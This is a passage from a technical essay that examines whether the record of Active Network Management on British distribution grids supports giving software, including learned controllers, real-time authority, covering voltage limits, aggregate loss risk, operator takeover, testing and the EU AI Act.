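Orkney's software has cut generators without an operator's approval since 2009, and by 2020 British schemes controlled about 1.3 GW. One could argue from this that grid companies can safely give software real-time authority over other things too. The argument relies on five conditions that ANM seems to meet:

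- The software can only lower a generator's output, or restore it up to an agreed maximum.
- Its rules are fixed, and people can check them in advance.
- If the software fails, the generators have a safe output to fall back to.
- Independent protection stands behind it.
- People can take over.

The schemes' years of service are weak evidence on their own, because the public records do not show how often the schemes made mistakes. The conditions are stronger evidence, because they would keep the damage small even if mistakes were common. However, each condition has exceptions, and some are serious.

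### Cuts that can do harm

Lowering a generator's output relieves an overloaded cable, but a sudden cut can disturb the voltage supplied to nearby customers. On the 2-ohm line used earlier, a wind farm exporting 3 MW raises the voltage at its site by about 5 per cent, and stopping it all at once lowers the voltage by about the same amount. *11kV and 6.6kV Network Design* (Hood, 2024) limits the sudden change that curtailment may cause to 3 per cent in either direction, measured where the customer's connection meets the shared network. If other customers are connected at that site, the scheme could remove only about 1.8 MW in one step. It would have to remove the rest later, and the delay uses up operating margin.

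Some schemes also control consumption. UK Power Networks' *Curtailment and DERMS* describes flexible connections for sites whose demand would overload the network. The company's control system reduces the power these sites may import to a preset profile. The company is also adapting its flexible connections for large users such as data centres. The fact that the software can only reduce power is much less reassuring when it controls consumption. Curtailing a wind farm costs its owner money, but cutting supply makes drivers wait at a charging station and may spoil the stock in a cold store.

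### When many schemes cut together

A national grid needs generation to match demand at every moment, and a fail-safe cut to protect a full cable also removes power from that grid. Cutting one wind farm makes no difference to the national balance, but the cuts could add up if many schemes failed together.

Great Britain's transmission planning standard defines a "normal infeed loss risk" of 1,320 MW, the sudden loss of generation that the national system routinely prepares for. If a larger loss uses up the available frequency response, the frequency can fall far enough for relays on the distribution networks to start disconnecting customers. A NESO document describes relays designed to disconnect at least 60 per cent of a DNO's demand, in stages.

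The table compares that 1,320 MW with the generation that would be lost if the output of every generator in a group fell to zero. The 60 per cent column represents a windy day when not every generator is at full output.

| Generators that stop | Capacity (MW) | Loss at 60% output (MW) | Loss at full output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Power Networks' flexible connections, 2025/26 | 853 | 512 | 853 |
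| All British ANM schemes, July 2020 | 1,304 | 782 | 1,304 |
| The 2020 total with UK Power Networks' 2025/26 figure | 2,043 | 1,226 | 2,043 |
| Western Power Distribution's ANM generation if every accepted offer at the end of 2019 connects | 2,940 | 1,764 | 2,940 |

In 2020 the whole fleet could have stopped at full output and the loss would still have been 16 MW below the threshold. The third row is a rough guide to how far this has changed. It leaves out growth at the other five companies, and UK Power Networks' figure may include connections that are not ANM generators. The company reports 853 MW at 78 sites, up from 458 MW at 55 the year before. That is an increase of 395 MW, but the company says just over 313 MW went live during the year. Losing a 2,200 MW fleet at 60 per cent output would reach the threshold.

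The schemes are unlikely to all fail at once. Different companies run them on separate servers, and National Grid's distribution business typically installs three copies of each critical computing component, each able to carry the full load. But copies of the same program share the same bugs, and a faulty update from a shared supplier, the loss of a telecommunications network or a cyber attack could stop many sites together.

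The company plans for this. Hood's 2023 policy on load management capped the change in load across all its areas at 300 MW for any fault the network must withstand, including computer and communications faults, unless the national system operator agreed to more. In December 2024, Hood's network design policy raised the cap to the full 1,320 MW. For computer and communications failures, it also limited the rate of change to 300 MW a minute, so a loss of 1,320 MW would have to take at least 4.4 minutes. That greatly helps frequency response but is still too fast for reserve, which can take 20 minutes.

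The caps also apply to each company separately. If each of the six companies in the 2020 figures lost 300 MW through a shared cause, the country would lose 1,800 MW without any of them breaking even the older, stricter limit. Somebody has to consider the combined risk, and NESO is the obvious candidate.

Cutting generation more slowly is better for the national electricity system but puts more strain on the cable. It therefore suits National Grid's schemes, which keep spare capacity for the next fault, better than Orkney's.

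A local controller that has lost all communications could still take some account of the state of the national grid, because the frequency is nearly the same all over Great Britain and any site can measure it. If the frequency was already low, the controller could wait a little longer before cutting a generator's output. Waiting would be wrong on a cable with no spare capacity, so designers would have to decide network by network whether to allow it.

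### Rules that people can read but not fully test

The "last in, first off" rule is simple enough for a generator owner to check by hand. Shetland's rules were also fixed and written down, but they drove wind farms either to full output or to zero. Anyone could have derived this from the formulas in a few lines of algebra, but the scheme's designers apparently did not, and the problem emerged during operation.

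A rule is also easier to check on its own than on a network. Hood acknowledges that the company's design engineers have no tool to automatically assess every possible next fault under all relevant loading conditions. They may study a few scenarios they believe to be the worst.

Suppose a network has 10 switches that can each be open or closed, 20 possible next faults and 10 typical combinations of wind and demand. That makes 1,024 × 20 × 10 = 204,800 cases, which a computer would finish in under six hours at a tenth of a second each. That number is manageable, but the engineers also need software to set up and assess the cases, and a network model accurate enough to make the results useful.

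A large advantage of fixed rules is that, when something goes wrong, staff can find the faulty rule, replace it and predict how the system will behave afterwards, as SSEN's staff could on Shetland.

### What people can take over, and how fast

Independent protection is the strongest of the five conditions on Orkney, but the attack in Poland showed that protection is not always independent in practice. Protection is also too blunt for a DNO to use routinely in place of curtailment.

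If the software is switched off, an operator may not be able to do its work by hand, because some responses are needed within minutes. SP Energy Networks asked its control engineers how they would use equipment ratings that allow a heavier load for a short time. Its *Recommendations on Operational Policy and Practice* (2015) reports that ratings lasting 5 to 10 minutes were of little use to them, because they needed longer than that just to identify an unplanned outage, understand its implications and form a plan. Such ratings made sense only if the response was automatic.

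Even in Currie's mildest scenario for Orkney, a flow rising at the fastest possible rate would go from 37 MW to about 60 MW in five minutes, on cables rated at 40 MW. An operator who took five minutes to understand the situation would be far too late to prevent the overload.

An operator who takes over has to reduce generation before deciding what to do next. Turning the scheme off does this, since it stops the ANM generators. Restoring output by hand is much slower, so people cannot do the scheme's job. If it took 30 seconds to choose and send each set point, 23 customers would take more than 11 minutes, and by then the wind would have changed for the first of them. Set points that were safe without constant adjustment would have to suit the worst hour, which for Orkney's ANM generators means zero output.

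This is acceptable for ANM because stopping is usually tolerable. It would be a poor safeguard for software that has to keep working, such as a system that restores customers' supplies after a fault.

SP Energy Networks said that as automation spreads, its control room engineers will manage a network with more automatic control but also "a greater number of potential modes of failure". Automatic switching, thermal limits and voltage control can combine in many ways, and an engineer has to work out which combination is active before intervening. The remark came from trials of other kinds of automation, but it applies equally to ANM.

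The company's reply was mostly about people. Engineers should be involved from the design stage and trained in how each system behaves, both normally and during faults. The control room's main display should show what the automation is doing. New systems should not need constant attention, but operators should always be able to take manual control. A new tool outside the main system should have a named owner in the team that uses it, because otherwise nobody is likely to use or maintain it.

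These recommendations are sensible, but two of them conflict. A system that needs no attention for months gives engineers little practice at running it, yet they have to take over when it behaves strangely. Training that includes rehearsing failures can help, as can extra staff. UK Power Networks' *DSO Operations* describes the company's dedicated control-room team, which monitors customers with flexible connections.

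Hood's policy adds some engineering remedies. Where two schemes act on the same area, designers must check that they do not operate incorrectly together. Engineers may no longer install schemes outside the approved categories. Detectable failures must appear in the control room as high-priority alarms. This works well for a single fault, but a communications failure at 50 sites may set off 50 of these alarms at once, and the engineer needs to know that they have one cause.

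### What survives without fixed rules

Hood's policy allows a relay, a program or a person to calculate the necessary curtailment. The basic functions are the same in each case: detect the problem, calculate, instruct, act and record. By that logic, an optimiser or a learned controller could take over the calculation without any change to the rest of the scheme.

Most of the five conditions would still hold. A separate device at each site could still enforce the agreed maximum, and the safety of the fail-safe output would not change. Circuit protection does not depend on how the controller chose its set points, and the off switch would also work.

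The condition that suffers is checking the rules in advance. With an optimiser, people can still read the objective and the limits, but they may not foresee the result. In the earlier loop, cutting wind farm A by 1 MW takes 2/3 MW off the overloaded line, and cutting the newer wind farm B takes off 1/3 MW. To respect the queue, suppose a designer makes a lost megawatt at A count 2.1 times as much as one at B. The cost of removing 1 MW from the line is then

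for A: 2.1 ÷ 2/3 = 3.15

for B: 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3.00

The optimiser correctly cuts B. If a small change in the network then shifts the two factors to 0.68 and 0.32, the costs become 3.09 for A and 3.13 for B, and the optimiser cuts A instead. A change of little more than one percentage point has moved the whole cut from one owner to another and broken the connection agreement. No alarm sounds, because the line is still safe. A designer who anticipates this problem can prevent it with a much larger weight or a strict rule on the order.

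Nobody can read the rule a learned controller follows, so engineers have to infer it from tests. If a controller makes no errors in n independent tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in a million decisions would therefore take about three million tests without an error. At one decision every five minutes, the longest interval National Grid's standard allows, those tests would take more than 28 years of operation. A simulator can run them faster, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

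Change control also becomes harder. Retraining produces a new controller, which would very likely count as a significant change requiring a fresh assessment. A controller that kept learning in service would have no stable version to assess.

Operators would also find it harder to know when to intervene. If a scheme that uses a queue curtails an older generator while a newer one runs, the engineer can see straight away that something looks wrong. With an optimiser or a learned controller, there might be a good reason for the same pattern, and the engineer could not tell from the screen whether there was.

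On networks with good physical safeguards, a learned controller could therefore do only limited damage to cables. The safeguards would do much less to protect generator owners, who could lose money through curtailment that nobody could explain. The record of ANM supports delegating a decision to software when a mistake would do little harm and someone else can stop it in time. It gives little support for delegating other decisions, however well the software performs in tests.

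### The law on AI in grid control

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. An ANM scheme must first count as AI to fall under this rule. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. On that reading, Orkney's measurement and queue would fall outside the Act, as would a table of limits prepared by an engineer.

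Optimal power flow is closer to the legal definition of AI, but a conventional optimiser probably still falls outside it, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude established methods of mathematical optimisation. A controller trained by reinforcement learning clearly meets the definition.

It would then have to be a safety component. The recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety. A learned controller that kept cables from overheating would probably qualify. A learned wind forecast that fed a fixed rule is harder to classify, particularly if separate protection would limit the consequences of a bad forecast.

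The Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logs, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, with the ability to override or stop the system. ANM schemes already have much of this, but under the Act the people in charge would also need to understand the system's limitations. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses of this kind.

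The Act does not apply to DNOs running British networks, but a supplier that sold the same learned controller in Ireland would have to comply with it there. In Great Britain, Ofgem's May 2025 guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence, in proportion to the risk of each use. It relies on companies' existing legal duties instead of creating separate rules for AI. A DNO that replaced its queue with a learned controller would therefore remain responsible for the safety of its network and for any cuts its contracts did not allow.
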